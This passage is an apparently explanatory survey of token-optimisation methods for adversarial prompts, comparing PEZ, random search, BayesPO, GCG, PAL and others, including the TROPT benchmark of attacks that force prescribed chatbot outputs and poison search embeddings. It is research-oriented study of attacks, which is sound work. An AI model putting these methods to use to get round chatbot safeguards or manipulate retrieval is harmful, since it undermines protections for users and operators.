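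Suppose two tokens have embeddings of 0 and 1, the loss is $(e-1)^2/2$, and the step size is 0.2. The slope at 0 is −1, so each step adds 0.2 to the continuous copy as long as 0 is the nearest token. The copy moves from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The nearest token is then the one at 1, where the loss and slope are both zero, so the search ends. A method that rounds to a real token after every step and discards the unrounded vector would move to 0.2 and return to 0 each time. It would need a step size above 0.5 to reach the token at 1. Rounding only once, after ordinary training of free vectors, avoids this problem but often ruins the result, as Akar found.

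Wen and colleagues took the idea for PEZ from networks with binary weights, which are trained by also storing a continuous copy of each weight. PEZ also resembles straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, since the model receives real tokens while the update applies to continuous numbers. It has the same weakness, which is that the gradient at a real token can poorly predict the loss at neighbouring tokens. The continuous copy can also stay near the boundary between two tokens, so that the text switches back and forth.An implementation can reduce this problem by keeping the best text found so far rather than the last one.

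They trained prompts of ten tokens for film-review sentences on GPT-2 Large, then tried the best five from each method on a bigger model, OPT-6.7B. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Method | GPT-2 Large | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Template without a prompt | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| Rounding after every step | 87.6 | 65.3 |
| Rounding after every step, with added noise | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| PEZ | 88.1 | 72.4 |
| Free vectors | 93.4 | not usable |

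On the model used for training, PEZ was no better than the methods that round after every step, and it had a clear lead only after the transfer. Free vectors beat all the real-token prompts by about five points, but they can't be moved to a model with different embeddings. The gap was similar when Wen and colleagues trained on only four news articles per topic, where free vectors scored 79.9 per cent and PEZ scored 74.2.

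These results provide little evidence about how PEZ compares with candidate testing. Wen and colleagues call their rounding baseline a version of AutoPrompt, but it omits the step that measures each candidate's true loss, which they considered too computationally demanding.

### Swaps at random

Random search builds the shortlist without a gradient. The attacker draws a batch of single-token changes at random, measures the loss of each and keeps the best. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* that the search has to sample tokens rather than points in embedding space. A random step from an embedding in a space with hundreds of dimensions usually leads to a point that is still nearest to the original token, so rounding would return the same text.

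Random search works better when good swaps are common. If 1 per cent of all swaps lower the loss, a random batch of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one of them, and a batch of 512 has a 99 per cent chance. If only one swap in a thousand lowers the loss, these chances drop to 10 and 40 per cent. Random search therefore tends to slow down as the text improves and good swaps become rare. A gradient helps if it puts more good swaps on the shortlist. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so computing the gradient adds less than 1 per cent to the computation needed to test 512 swaps.

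Random search is mainly useful to an attacker who has no gradients but receives scores. If the attacker sees only labels, most swaps in a single text leave the label unchanged, so the attacker can't tell a helpful swap from a useless one. The problem is smaller for a trigger shared by many inputs, because the attacker can count how many of their labels change.

Williams and colleagues compared PEZ, GCG, random search and other methods on the harmless task of finding a prompt that recreates a given picture. The optimisers effectively lowered their loss, which came from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. But ordinary image captions often produced pictures closer to the original, so a better search over tokens doesn't help much when the loss measures the wrong thing.

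### Accepting some steps that raise the loss

All of these searches can get stuck when two tokens have to change together. In the earlier example, "where who" is better than "who where", but every path from "who where" to "where who" goes through worse strings.

Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, avoid this by drawing prompts at random, with better prompts more likely. They give each prompt $s$ an energy

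$$U(s)=-\log P(s)-\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid s,x_i),$$

which is low if the prompt is fluent and leads the model from each example input $x_i$ to its correct output $y_i$. The method aims to visit each prompt with a probability proportional to $e^{-U(s)}$. At one position at a time, it draws a new token $v$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\,(e(v)-e)\cdot\nabla U-\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert e(v)-e\rVert_p^p\Big).$$

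The first term contains HotFlip's estimate, so tokens that seem to lower the energy are more likely. The second term makes distant tokens, for which the linear estimate is usually least reliable, less likely. The step size $\alpha$ sets how strongly distance counts.

The method then measures the true energy of the new prompt $s'$ and accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{e^{-U(s')}\,q(s\mid s')}{e^{-U(s)}\,q(s'\mid s)}\right),$$

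where $q(s'\mid s)$ is the probability of proposing $s'$ from $s$. The ratio corrects for errors in the gradient's estimate, because a bad proposal usually fails this test. It also lets some worse prompts through. If the losses in the two-word example are energies and both directions are equally likely proposals, the step from "who where" to "who who" raises the energy by 1 and succeeds with a probability of $e^{-1}$, or 37 per cent. From there a single swap leads to "where who".

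Zhou and Ou run several searches in parallel to cross higher barriers, dividing the energy by a different temperature in each. At a temperature of 4, the same step succeeds 78 per cent of the time. This temperature differs from the one in Gumbel-Softmax, since every search still uses real tokens. The searches occasionally exchange prompts, so a good prompt found at a high temperature can reach the search at temperature 1. In a test on completing a line of poetry, a single search got stuck near a wrong line, while the parallel searches recovered the right one.

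Zhou and Ou then applied the method to prompts that a language model had written for 24 small tasks. Average accuracy rose from 60.04 to 63.23 per cent, mostly because of gains on tasks that the original prompt had misdescribed. On some tasks accuracy fell even though the energy also fell, because the prompt overfitted a very small set of examples. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the acceptance test needs the probability of the reverse step. This requires a gradient at the new prompt as well as the old one, for each position in each search.

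### Fourteen methods with the same computing budget

Most papers on these methods compare them under different conditions, which makes their claims hard to combine. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) put fourteen of them into one software framework and gave each the same limit on computation, roughly that of one standard GCG run. In a task taken from research on attacks against chatbots, each method searched for 20 tokens that would make a prescribed output as likely as possible. *TROPT* tested the methods on four open language models, with 45 runs per model, and ranked them in each run from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss they reached.

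The table shows some of the results. PAL and MAC are variants of GCG. MAC carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, and RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient.

| Method | Source of the changes | Candidates tested per step | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient | 128 | about 3 |
| MAC | Gradient with memory | 256 | about 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient | 512 | about 4.5 |
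| RAL | Random numbers | 32 | about 5 |
| GBDA | Gradient of mixtures | None until the end | behind all of these |
| PEZ | Gradient on a continuous copy | None | behind all of these |
| HotFlip | Gradient | None | last |

A difference between two average ranks must be at least 1.48 to be statistically significant. PAL ranked significantly better than GCG, while GCG and RAL did not differ significantly. HotFlip ranked significantly worse than every other method.

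RAL, which tests candidates without a gradient, did much better than HotFlip, which uses a gradient without testing. This suggests that measuring true losses matters more than having a gradient. The gradient still seems to help, because PAL, which uses one, finished about two places ahead of RAL. But PAL also checked four times as many candidates per step, which may explain some of its lead.

The number of candidates also makes the tie between RAL and GCG harder to interpret. A standard GCG run has 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 tests. With 32 candidates per step, the same number of tests allows about 8,000 steps. RAL may match GCG because it makes many small improvements quickly, and GCG might do better with smaller batches. PAL's lead over GCG is consistent with this explanation.

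The methods ranked similarly in a second test, on four embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for use in search engines. Each method added 30 tokens to a passage to bring its vector close to those of certain search queries. PAL, MAC and GCG led again, and the rank correlation with the first test was 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. In both tests, unlike in the work on image prompts, attacks with a lower loss were mostly more successful.

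The comparison has weaknesses that affect relaxation in particular. Ben-Tov and Sharif took most settings from the original papers and did not tune them for each model and task. GBDA comes from attacks that start close to a readable text, but here it started from random tokens and kept a fixed temperature. Lowering the temperature might have brought its mixtures closer to real tokens. Some methods that build a text one token at a time stopped after less than a tenth of the budget, so their ranks understate what they can do in a short time.

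No such ranking exists for text classifiers. Ben-Tov and Sharif used GCG successfully against one classifier, but only as a demonstration. Earlier results suggest that the choice of method matters less for classifiers: HotFlip and GBDA both fooled news classifiers on nearly every article. Even a weak search can push a classifier into some wrong class, which is an easier goal than making a language model produce one particular output.

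### Searching for a text or training a program

All fourteen methods search for a single piece of text. A separate search for each surname would not reprogram the question classifier, because the attacker would already need to know each name's origin to search for a string that gives the right label.

A fixed trigger avoids this problem when the victim model can process the input directly, as in AutoPrompt. A film review is already valid text for a language model, so the same few tokens can lead to different answers for different reviews. Most letters of a surname are not in the question classifier's vocabulary, so they have to be translated into tokens that are.

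Token swaps could in principle train the simplest translator, a substitution table. With 66 symbols and 1,205 words, there are 79,464 ways to change one entry. The attacker could estimate the effect of each change by adding up HotFlip's scores over every place the symbol occurs, then measure the true loss of the best candidates on a batch of surnames. Every test would use real tokens, so there would be no gap between training and use. None of these studies tried this, and plain substitution was the weakest program in Neekhara and colleagues' experiments.

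The method does not extend easily to a window of five letters, because a full table would be enormous. The vocabulary remapping instead uses scores, continuous numbers that many inputs share. Changing one score slightly may change no words, or it may change words in hundreds of surnames. Gumbel-Softmax gives a gradient for all these scores at once. Learning these scores is a different task from finding 20 good tokens, and the ranking in *TROPT* doesn't measure how well relaxation does it.
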